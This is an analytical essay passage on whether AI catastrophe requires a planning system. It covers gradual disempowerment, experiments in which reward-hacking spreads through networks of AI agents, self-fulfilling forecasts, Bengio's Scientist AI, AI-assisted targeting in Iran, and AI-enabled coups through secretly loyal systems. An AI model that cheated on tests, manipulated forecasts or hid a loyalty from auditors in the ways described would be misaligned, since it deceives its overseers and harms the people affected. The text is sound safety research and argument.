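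Suppose two rival boards are each deciding whether to drop their meetings. Each board rates the outcome 4 (best) if it alone drops them, 3 if both keep them, 2 if both drop them, and 1 if it alone keeps them. Whatever the other does, a board gains a point by dropping its meetings, so both drop them and get 2 each instead of 3. Critch calls this a failure of bargaining, which better-aligned AI would not automatically fix.

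Christiano answered that a system that keeps its owners happy day to day while drifting from what they really want is a standard case of misalignment. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, added that a few governments could force a slowdown, and that honest AI advisers would tell them their lives depended on it. Carlsmith also disagrees with Critch about priorities and says he would feel much better if people could align a single system with its designers.

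The original Production Web is not a clear false negative for the planning criterion. Its companies run on AI systems whose true objectives nobody understands, so they are planners with faulty objectives, which is what Carlsmith worries about. The version with the boards is a harder case for the criterion, because the chief executive follows its instructions and warns its owners about the result, and inspecting it for a hidden plan to gain power would find none.

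### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a broader argument that people could lose control without any AI system setting out to take it. They make six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these institutions on their side deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the institutions need their work. Coffee reaches a customer because she has money, which she has mainly because she can do something useful.
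3. If AI does the work, both kinds of influence weaken. States that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens than states that live on taxes. Automated security forces would not refuse orders, as the KGB's commandos did in 1991.
4. Institutions already reward some things that harm people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one institution spreads to the others, as when rich companies influence laws and public opinion. A remedy can also move the trouble elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people come to depend on the state just as the state stops depending on them.
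6. If the institutions all drift in the same direction, people may lose the ability to influence events or even to support themselves, and this loss could be permanent.

All this could happen even if every AI system correctly followed its instructions. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Subramanyam Sahoo, 2026) describes one route, in which institutions treat human judgement as a slow and expensive step and hand more decisions to AI. People then lose the skills they would need to challenge those decisions.

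The first claim needs more support than it gets. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that the argument assumes today's institutions are aligned well enough with people to correct their own mistakes, and that misjudging this alignment would affect every later step. Still, an institution that serves people badly now could serve them worse once it no longer needed them.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that wages may disappear but doesn't think humanity as a whole would become poor, because some people would still own companies and other assets, and AI could invest on their behalf. He expects wealth and power to become concentrated among a few people, and doubts that those running the leading states and AI companies would lose control too. If they had honest AI advisers, they would see the danger coming, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement.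 He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Kulveit replied that ownership matters only as far as the state is willing to enforce it, and that formal power can become ceremonial. British officials collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends them. British history supports the claim that formal power can become ceremonial, but another reader pointed out that the kings did not lose their power peacefully. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne in a revolution.

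Jedlička's longer critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), centres on resistance. He argues that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat the public as onlookers. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier workers. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules. The mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause a "social singularity", his term for an upheaval large enough to change how AI develops.

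Kulveit had already answered part of this in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025). He says that people who study the economy tend to expect the state to step in, while others rely on culture to restrain the state. Each answer is reasonable, but the economy, the state and culture would all be coming to need people less at the same time. This is a good reply to anyone who relies on a single safeguard, but a weaker one to Jedlička, because people can strike or revolt while employers and armies still need them. Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them, so much depends on whether people object while they still have the power to force a response.

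### Cheating that spreads between agents

Experiments with groups of AI agents provide more direct evidence that a group can go wrong when its members mostly behave well on their own. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems, each with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task, and forbade writing code to get around a test. An agent that made the faulty test pass by writing such code had cheated.

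Most of the 17 experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Its behaviour depended heavily on what it saw of its teammates' work:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
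| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Agents also cheated without an example to copy. After reading one sentence saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw neither the sentence nor any earlier work. Agents seem to have treated acceptance partly as permission. Those that saw the cheat also learned how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass, which may explain why many copied the cheat even after a reviewer had rejected it.

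Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code from six neighbours, without labels showing whether the system had accepted it. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time.

The agents could plan, but the spread of cheating across the network was not part of any agent's plan. In another experiment, 53 of 84 agents cheated when the cheater recommended its method in a chat message, and 54 of 84 cheated without the message. The recommendation made no difference because seeing the code was enough to lead agents to cheat.

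After a warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents still cheated if nobody had marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Within a single conversation, however, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not.

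The results come from one kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differed, with Claude Opus 5.5 reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so how the models rank may depend on the setting.

Cheating also spread among agents working on mathematics in a Google DeepMind case study, where one of 100 agents found a way to fool the automatic proof grader. According to the technology site tbreak, the agents had honestly solved 37 problems, and the trick then helped them get through the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents audited the fake proofs, warned others or complained, but they had no tools to stop the cheating.

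It is less clear how much bad behaviour spread among the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Some of those agents may have found encouragement there for what they were already doing.

### Larger planners or missed dangers

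A group can reasonably be said to plan if treating it as a planner predicts something that its members' own aims and circumstances don't. It isn't enough that the members plan. The tobacco companies pass this test because their policy survived changes of leadership, and the automated chief executive also passes. The market in banned alcohol fails because each smuggler's interest in profit already explains why the market recovered. Vaid's networks also fail, because what each agent could see explains the spread without any shared aim.

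If a company counts as a planner, an inspector has to decide where the planner ends. An inspector who checked the automated chief executive's four programs one at a time would miss the planner they form together. But if the inspector draws the boundary broadly, the criterion rules out very little, because almost any harm can be traced to some group that includes a planner, even if that group is just one person with a tool.

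Companies also show that some false positives remain after adding Carlsmith's other conditions. Many large companies plan, understand what power would do for them, and outperform any individual at engineering or business strategy. They would count as APS systems if Carlsmith didn't class them as human, yet few threaten catastrophe. If a company replaced its staff with programs one by one, it would at some point stop being human by his classification, perhaps without any change in its behavior at the time.

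The criterion is weakened more if competitive pressure or the spread of cheating counts as a false negative, because harm can then resist correction even though no agent or group plans for that result. Unlike a bacterial infection, these processes are carried out by agents that plan, so a check for planning would flag their members. But it would also flag the members of harmless groups, and correcting one member may achieve little if another takes its place.

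The remedies differ too. In Vaid's networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when those agents stayed silent. The models and their objectives were the same in both cases.

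## Predictors and plan-writing oracles

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. People have long proposed oracles as a safer kind of AI because somebody else decides what to do with the answers. But an answer can change the world even if nothing in the system aimed for that change, so oracles may be false negatives for the planning criterion. Forecasting systems are the easiest oracles to analyse.

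### Forecasts that change what they predict

Suppose 10,000 people will come to a festival whatever happens, and one more will come for every two people in the published forecast. If the organiser forecasts 10,000, then 15,000 come. If she then uses each year's attendance as the next year's forecast, her forecasts rise to 15,000, 17,500, 18,750 and so on, and approach 20,000, where the forecast is exactly right. At that point attendance is double what it would have been without a forecast, although she only ever corrected her own errors.

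Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give this effect a mathematical form. Machine learning usually assumes that data come from a fixed distribution D. In their version the distribution is D(θ), which depends on θ, the parameters of the model that people are using. If ℓ is the loss (the penalty for error) on a data point Z, there are two ways for a model to be good:

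- An optimal model has the lowest average loss on the data that it brings about itself. It minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] with Z drawn from D(θ).
- A stable model, θ*, has the lowest average loss of any model on the data that θ* brings about. It minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] with Z drawn from D(θ*), so retraining leaves it unchanged.

At the festival, 20 is both stable and optimal because the error there is zero. When the outcome is uncertain, the stable forecast and the optimal one can differ. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same thing can happen when forecasting whether a struggling shop will close, if its suppliers read the forecast. Suppose the shop's chance of closing this year is 70%, plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. Retraining settles on a forecast of 75%, which is then the true chance, and the expected squared error is 0.1875. A forecast of 83%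 has a lower expected error, 0.1833, even though the true chance is then only 77%. The exaggerated forecast makes the closure more certain and so easier to predict, which reduces the expected error by more than the inaccuracy adds.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters shift by one unit, γ is the least that the loss curves upwards, and β limits how fast its slope can change. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε has to be below 1. In the festival example, it is 0.5. If each forecast visitor attracted 1.5 more, the forecasts would go 10, 25, 47.5 and keep rising until they reached the region's population. If the public avoided crowds, so that attendance were 10 minus the forecast, the forecasts would alternate between 0 and 10 forever.

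Retraining can also fail to settle if the loss doesn't curve enough. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a different kind of learning algorithm reaches stability under weaker conditions. These algorithms have low regret, meaning that they do nearly as well over time as the best fixed model would have done.

### A bank with three honest forecasts

Some events have several forecasts that would each come true. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts a run on a bank, which depositors read before deciding whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is p, the probability of a run is

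p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

The product is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so any of these forecasts would be honest.

Suppose the newspaper covers many such banks and keeps replacing its forecast with the rate of runs it observes. A forecast that starts at 50% will drift down to 10%, and one that starts at 70% will climb to 90%. A forecast of 60% would match the observed rate, but it doesn't last because any small error pushes the next forecast further away. Retraining therefore settles on one of two self-fulfilling forecasts, depending on the newspaper's first guess.

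The high value is also hard to correct. If a regulator persuaded the newspaper to publish 80% instead of 90%, the forecast would climb back toward 90%, through 82% and 84%, as new results came in. She would have to get it below 60% for the change to last. The AI doesn't need to represent regulators or depositors for this to happen.

Asking for accuracy doesn't determine which forecast to publish, because forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected squared error. A forecaster that accounts for its own influence on the outcome can have a lower expected error than either.

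| Forecast of a run | Actual chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The error is lowest when the AI announces that a bank run is certain. An AI that minimised its error in this way would cause a run nearly every time, even though nobody asked for one.

A better formula for scoring forecasts only partly helps. A strictly proper scoring rule makes an honest forecast the best choice when forecasts don't influence the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every such rule sometimes gives a dishonest forecast the best score, even when only one honest forecast is available. For yes-or-no questions, they can design rules that make the dishonesty arbitrarily small. But the stakes then become extremely uneven, so a human expert might earn millions of dollars for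 accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. These rules would also still favour either the highest or the lowest honest forecast. With three or more possible outcomes, no rule can make the dishonesty arbitrarily small.

Oesterheld and colleagues get better results by changing what the forecaster optimises. If training treats the outcome probabilities as fixed while it adjusts the forecast, as the newspaper's retraining does, the forecast can settle only where it is honest. The forecaster then gains nothing by favouring one honest forecast over another, although the starting point still affects which one it reaches. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead has predictors compete in a zero-sum game, so a predictor that makes the world easier to forecast helps its rival as much as itself.

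Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) raises the same worry. The staff of a start-up argue over whether their prediction machine will learn to manipulate people. Training corrects only the machine's wrong predictions, so it would not correct a self-fulfilling prophecy. The story also compares the machine to a prediction market, where a trader can bet on an event and then cause it. That is a more serious problem than the newspaper's, because the trader plans. If training produced something like that trader inside a predictor, the predictor's influence on the world would no longer be accidental.

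### The paperclip program

Other oracles write plans. Carlsmith does not count a system as a planner if it generates plans without using them to promote its own objectives. This seems to leave a gap in the criterion, since a plan can do as much harm regardless of what wrote it.

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 story and essay on LessWrong, is about this gap. Its main character has built a text predictor with better intuition than any human but no goals, no memory between answers, and no capacity for more than about ten seconds' worth of human thought at a time. He asks it for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When he asks for a better way, it writes a short program that would do three things:

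1. Ask the model for a list of ideas.
2. Ask the model, for each idea, to write code that carries it out.
3. Run all the code.

In the main version of the story, he reads the program and decides not to run it. The post then describes what might have happened if he had run it. The program might have crashed, since the model had to guess the command for calling itself (and the code, as printed, misspells a variable). It might have placed a dozen orders for paperclips. Or some of the calls might have detected poor coordination among the others and generated code to fix it, adding a clock, error handling and a shared database. The programs might then have spread across the local computers, and the best-organised group might have shut down the rest.

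The post attributes the danger to the quality of the model's answers, and treats agents as only the means by which such optimality causes harm. The model wrote an agent because an agent is a good way to get paperclips, and years of training had made the model good at finding good answers. Forbidding it to call itself wouldn't help much, because it could recommend calling some other model.

By Carlsmith's definition, the first version of the program is hardly a planner, because it runs every idea on the list without comparing their results. It is closer to a selection process whose trials take place in the real world. The later version, which records results, criticises its own work and changes course, is almost certainly a planner. So agentic planning does cause the catastrophe in the story, and an inspector applying the criterion would detect it in the running system, but would have passed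 the model if they had looked only at that.

The model may also have been doing more planning than it seems. The post acknowledges that the model considered what the program would do and how that related to the question, which is a good part of planning. Whether it was planning depends on why it gave that answer. It was completing a text if it predicted that a helpful expert would write such a program, but it was planning on the user's behalf if it compared answers by how many paperclips each would produce. Carlsmith allows that a system which only answers questions can plan in this way.

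Several readers were unconvinced. One complained that the post presented an intuition as an argument, and thought it plainly false that agency and optimisation power are independent. This reader argued that people have to keep thinking while they carry out a plan, so imagining one system that does all the thinking and another that only executes is misleading. The reader granted that at the limit of ability an oracle might be one line of code away from an agent, but thought that reasoning about the limit confuses people about realistic systems. The post's author replied that the model in the story does produce its actions one step at a time, in response to what has happened, and that being good at choosing a next step is still different from taking it.

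The reply is fair, and current language-model agents work in much this way. But it doesn't answer the objection about realistic systems. In the story, the model has to write robust code for computers it knows almost nothing about, and keep doing so through thousands of calls. The story mostly assumes that a good enough text predictor would manage this.

In another exchange in the comments, a reader pointed out that an extremely precise measurement may require dangerous equipment, but the result is just a number on paper. The author answered that a number is safe because it can convey so little besides the answer. That reasoning works for the width of an atom, but a forecast of a bank run is also just a number, and publishing it could cause the run.

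### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, leads the most developed attempt to make a powerful AI that only predicts. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues say that agency depends on intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness, each of which is a matter of degree. They argue that a system needs all three to escape human control. Their proposed Scientist AI would be intelligent but have few affordances and no goals.

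Scientist AI combines a world model, which produces theories that explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses them to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true. The estimate is an average over all the theories, with more weight given to those that are simpler and fit the data better. Suppose two equally simple theories fit the data equally well, and one gives an experiment a 40% chance of releasing a toxin while the other gives it no chance. Ordinary training might settle on either theory. Scientist AI should report 20%, which would be enough for a cautious laboratory to cancel the experiment. Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action when the estimated risk is too high.

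They know that an oracle can influence the world through its answers, and cite performative prediction as a reason for concern. They propose several precautions:

- Training uses a fixed set of data and never rewards the system for what happens after it gives an answer.
- The system keeps no memory from one question to the next, so it has nowhere to store a long-term aim.
- Operators reject contradictory questions. If the premise is impossible, every probability is equally correct, and a hidden agenda could exploit that freedom.
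- Operators can ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer. A second copy of the system then estimates whether releasing the answer would do harm.
- Simpler theories count for more. Each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its weight, so a hidden agenda that took ten bits to describe would make a theory 1,024 times less likely.

Asking a predictor what would happen if nobody saw its answer removes any reason to manipulate, but makes the answer less accurate once it is published. In the festival example, the correct answer is 10, but publishing it would bring 15. A training set also stays fixed only until the next update. A company that retrained its predictor on new data every year would be doing what the newspaper did, and could end up at 90% without ever rewarding the system for influence.

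The argument from simplicity is the least convincing. Any good theory of the world has to describe people, who plan, so it already contains most of what a planner needs. Reusing that description might take far fewer bits than describing a planner from scratch. Bengio and colleagues add that planning a takeover would use up computation the system needs for its predictions, but they acknowledge that this threat needs more research.

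They also acknowledge that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent with some goal would do next, carrying out the answers and reporting back the results. This is more or less the paperclip program. As remedies, they propose guardrails, restricted access and law.

LawZero, the Montreal non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, is now trying to build the system. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training assistants to please gives them unintended goals, because it teaches them to take account of the effects of their words. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to avoid this. The first is to label each claim in the training data with its source, so that a thousand flat-Earth web pages teach the system about the people who wrote them. The second, called consequence invariance, is to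 make sure that training would go exactly the same way whatever anyone wanted the predictions to bring about.

To deal with performative prediction, they would ask the system during training how likely an event would be if it gave each possible answer. They admit that checking these hypothetical answers accurately is an open problem. If several forecasts would each prove accurate once given, they suggest choosing among them without regard to the consequences, for example by picking the one that commits least about the future. In the bank example, the least committal of the three honest forecasts is 60%, which makes a run six times as likely as a forecast of 10% would. Choosing this way removes the system's motive to steer events, but banks would still prefer the 10% forecast.

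In July 2026 LawZero released a mathematical safety case. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that a predictor could do serious harm through a hidden agenda only if it were dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers. Training does not push towards such a pattern, and the training objective penalises the errors it would require. Under the stated assumptions, training is therefore very unlikely to produce such a predictor. LawZero has proposed experiments to test these assumptions. The argument does not cover misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the predictor.

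LawZero also concludes that accuracy and safety reinforce each other. This holds when the danger is a predictor that conceals risks, because concealment makes its estimates less accurate. But in the bank case, two equally accurate forecasts have very different results, and a more accurate predictor would not help anyone choose between them.

A related worry is that a model might behave differently in training. Researchers at LawZero disturbed the internal activity of ordinary language models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters as the models read a passage, then asked them which sentence had been affected. The models often answered with perfect accuracy. They could also learn to distinguish random noise from dropout, a technique often used in training that switches off parts of a network. These models were not versions of Scientist AI and had no apparent use for the information. But a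 predictor might be able to detect in a similar way that it is in training, so removing clues from the data may not be enough to keep it from learning about its own situation.

### Who does the planning

The bank's forecaster could reach a harmful answer in several ways. An AI that retrains on past results and ends up forecasting 90% has steered the depositors as a side effect, since each correction was based on what had already happened. An AI that works out how depositors will react, expects a 94.6% chance of a run and publishes 100% is planning. It has a world model and an objective, and it publishes a number it doesn't believe because of the effect that number will have. If investigators could read its real estimate, the gap between that and the published number would be good evidence of planning.

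A third AI could learn by trial and error to publish a forecast of 100% if its developers scored it on what happened after publication. It would do the same damage without representing any depositors. A check for planning would miss this AI, but checking whether the training score depends on the forecasts' effects would catch both it and the one that plans.

With Scientist AI, the person asking the questions may be the planner. Suppose an official asks for the chance of a bank run under each possible forecast and gets the numbers in the table. She publishes 10% because she wants the bank to survive. She has used the AI as her world model to compare outcomes, and acted on the comparison. An investor betting against the bank could use the same table to choose 100%. If the bank replaced the official with a script that always published the most profitable forecast, the script and the AI would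 together make a planner, although nobody had changed the AI.

The man who wanted paperclips was safe because he could read a few lines of code and see what they would do. He could not have done that with 10,000 lines or a hundred programs a day. If he had simply approved whatever the system suggested, he might as well have been another part of it, as Carlsmith remarks about automated companies.

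## Tools that become dangerous in human hands

An AI system that only predicts or writes plans becomes part of a planner when a person acts on its output. Some people conclude that catastrophe could come from AI that does no planning itself. Their argument has five steps:

1. A catastrophe of the kind Carlsmith fears takes advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
2. These don't have to be in the same system. An AI and its user can have them between them.
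3. People already plan, and already understand what power would do for them.
4. If people get a tool of unprecedented power, some of them will use it to take control.
5. So AI could lead to a catastrophe with advanced capability alone, perhaps years before anyone builds an APS system.

Strictly, the argument also requires that the three properties be sufficient for a catastrophe in some circumstances, because necessary conditions alone don't show that a catastrophe can happen.

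The main illustration is a new version of Nick Bostrom's story about a machine built to make paperclips. In the original, the machine plans strategically and decides to turn all available matter, including people, into paperclips. In the new version, it is superb at production but cannot plan strategically. A person who wants power breaks a takeover into steps the machine can carry out, makes the decisions at critical moments, hides the project and adds machines as it succeeds. Everyone else permanently loses control of the future, which would be an existential catastrophe even if the person and a few friends benefited.

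The story is vague about how much the machine does without planning. Another example is an intelligence agency whose AI infiltrates foreign governments' computers and manipulates public debate. The AI sets no goals of its own but excels at achieving the ones it is given. Carlsmith would still count it as a planner. It is hard to see how any system could outperform the best humans at political strategy or persuasion without something close to planning, so the argument works better for narrower tools.

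Stuxnet is a historical example of a tool that became dangerous in human hands. This computer worm, discovered in 2010, damaged Iran's uranium enrichment centrifuges. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted it. The attack took years of planning and detailed intelligence, but the worm itself followed fixed rules. It changed the centrifuges' speed while showing their operators recordings of normal readings, and it was programmed to stop spreading on June 24, 2012. It hid from the people who could have stopped it, as a power-seeking planner might, because its designers had worked out in advance what those people would look at. Like the Slammer worm, it could not get around a patch unless its designers found a way.

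### Does the person count as part of the system?

The obvious objection is that the person and the machine together have all three of Carlsmith's properties. On this view, the story confirms the criterion because the catastrophe still comes from a strategically aware planner that is partly human.

Defenders of the argument reply that such a combination differs from an APS system in practice:

- **Prevention.** Police, treaties and limits on access can stop people from misusing a tool. Keeping an AI from developing dangerous aims of its own is a technical problem that nobody has solved.
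- **Detection.** People have to communicate with their AI systems and buy what they need, which leaves traces that reasoning inside a single network doesn't.
- **Scale.** One person can direct only so many systems, while autonomous systems have no such limit.

Somebody still has to plan under this reply, so it can't show that catastrophe is possible without agency. It does show that a check for planning has to cover the users, and an inspector who has only the software can't check them. The differences in detection and scale are also reasons to worry less about human-directed AI than about an APS system. The case for worrying about human-directed AI first depends on it arriving sooner.

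The objection also creates a problem for the other side. An arsonist with a box of matches is a planner with a tool, but that doesn't help anyone decide which matches to regulate. As with companies, a criterion that defines the planner this broadly rules out very little.

Some critics say this danger isn't new, because nuclear weapons and pathogens are also dangerous in the wrong hands. Defenders answer that a single AI system could help with many kinds of attack, and that copying it costs almost nothing. The second point is stronger, because thieves can copy a stolen model onto thousands of computers within days, which they can't do with a warhead.

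### Biological design models

Biological design models fit the argument better than the paperclip machine. They learn patterns from large collections of natural protein or DNA sequences and propose new sequences with properties a scientist wants. The scientist chooses which proposals to test in a laboratory. Carlsmith lists classifying proteins among the tasks that don't seem to need planning or strategic awareness, at least at current levels of performance, and the same is probably true of proposing new proteins. A model trained only on sequences has no information about governments or off switches, and it does nothing between requests.

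AI models trained on genomes can already design simple viruses. In 2025 Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues used the Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of roughly 300 designs worked. Evo's developers had excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from its original training data.

A person who wanted to misuse such a model would still have to do most of the work. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and a wish to kill large numbers of people, and its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen. But its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s killed nobody, as far as anyone knows. The cult had plenty of plans but lacked the ability to carry them out. A tool that supplied part of that ability could matter a great deal, although a design alone doesn't provide laboratory skill.

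If someone released a pathogen that spread between people, it would keep spreading and evolving after the police had arrested the culprit and deleted the model. The person would have done all the planning, but the pathogen, which can't plan, would be harder to stop.

The remedies also differ from those for a planner. A language model can refuse a request that it recognises as dangerous. A model that handles only sequences can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone who intends to kill, so safety has to come from its training data, limits on access and screening by the companies that make DNA to order. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported that AI could redesign hazardous proteins so that those companies' screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The design models did not adapt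 to the update, but a determined person might, so whether this harm resists correction depends largely on the person.

### Choosing targets in Iran

In one case, a government openly did the planning and used AI to select military targets. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Palantir's Maven Smart System helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the total reached 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

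The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports a description of Maven by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It then identifies the unit best placed to strike each target and suggests how to attack and with which munitions. Matching units to targets resembles the work of an industrial scheduler, so parts of Maven probably plan by Carlsmith's standard. Nothing in the reporting suggests that Maven models how having power would help it. People decided to go to war and chose the war's aims.

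On the first day, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) gives the number of children as 123.

*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that the military's record of the site was out of date. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers who didn't compare old and new images would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that the military missed an analyst's note identifying the school and that its databases were not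 connected.

Accounts of AI's part in the mistake conflict:

- In March, Semafor's sources blamed people working from outdated information. Officials also told the New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*.
- In September, Outlook India reported that Pentagon investigators had found reliance on AI-assisted targeting to be a contributing factor, along with old intelligence and images. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.
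- The Decoder says that Anthropic's model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News that Claude did not draw up target lists (Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*).

By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. The public doesn't know how the school got onto that day's list, how long anyone spent checking it, or whether Maven contributed anything that an ordinary database would not have.

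Palantir's denial is compatible with the reported finding. Software that works as designed can still carry an error from an old record into a strike before anyone rechecks it. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If a careful review took half an hour, 21 people would have had to work around the clock to review them all, unless they had checked many of the targets before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time for such reviews. The supposed limit on scale is therefore weaker than it looks, because people can approve far more strikes than they can check.

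The claim that human-directed AI is easy to detect also looks doubtful. In February 2024 an American airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting, but Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, reports that the US military now says it cannot tell whether specific strikes, including this one, relied on machine learning.

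People also make such mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined Maven's early use in Somalia and found that civilian harm had increased, with no evidence that the system reduced it. The increase alone doesn't show that Maven caused it, since the number of strikes and the rules for approving them may also have changed.

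Maven did not resist correction, and the Pentagon could have paused it at any time. Brian Hudson says in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit or a public accounting after grave civilian harm, although Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that checking the answer afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, writing for Lawfare, holds the Pentagon responsible because it had scrapped practices introduced under President Biden to prevent this kind of mistake.

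### Coups that need fewer people

Nobody appears to have intended to hit a school in Minab, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) worry in *AI-enabled coups* about people who would deliberately use AI to seize power. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, as the KGB's commandos did in 1991. Advanced AI could replace those soldiers and officials.

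Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each independently has a 95% chance of going along with it. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.6%. If the plot needs only five people, the chance is 77%. Real plots can survive some refusals, and people influence one another, but a plotter who needs fewer helpers still has fewer people to persuade and fewer who might warn others.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make this possible:

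- **Open loyalty.** A head of state or a general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone who runs an AI project builds systems that pass every security test but later act for that person, for example after an army has deployed them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people keep for themselves AI that is better than any human at strategy, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons, and use it to gain power until they can take over.

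How much the AI has to plan varies within each route. If an officer picks the destination and gives the command to fire, a drone needs to plan only its path, and enough such drones could replace soldiers who would have refused orders. Replacing the officials who run a ministry would take AI that can plan. A secret loyalty could be a fixed response to a code word, but a system that had to avoid suspicion until it recognised the right moment to act would need strategic awareness. In the exclusive access route, a model that designs weapons might be as narrow as a protein model, but an AI strategist would have to plan, or at least write plans for its owners to carry out.

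A check for planning would flag much of the AI that could replace a plotter's helpers, but one for power-seeking aims of the AI's own might find nothing, because the danger comes from the AI's obedience. Aligning these systems better with the plotter would make them more dangerous. Davidson and colleagues therefore want AI developers to adopt rules against such uses, audit their systems for secret loyalties and give several parties access to the most capable models.

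A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters might also hand power to misaligned AI, because they would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily have people watch it while it did so. The commenter adds that if the AI took over a country and then gave it to the plotters, that would at least be evidence that alignment was working.

### What Carlsmith means by "unintended"

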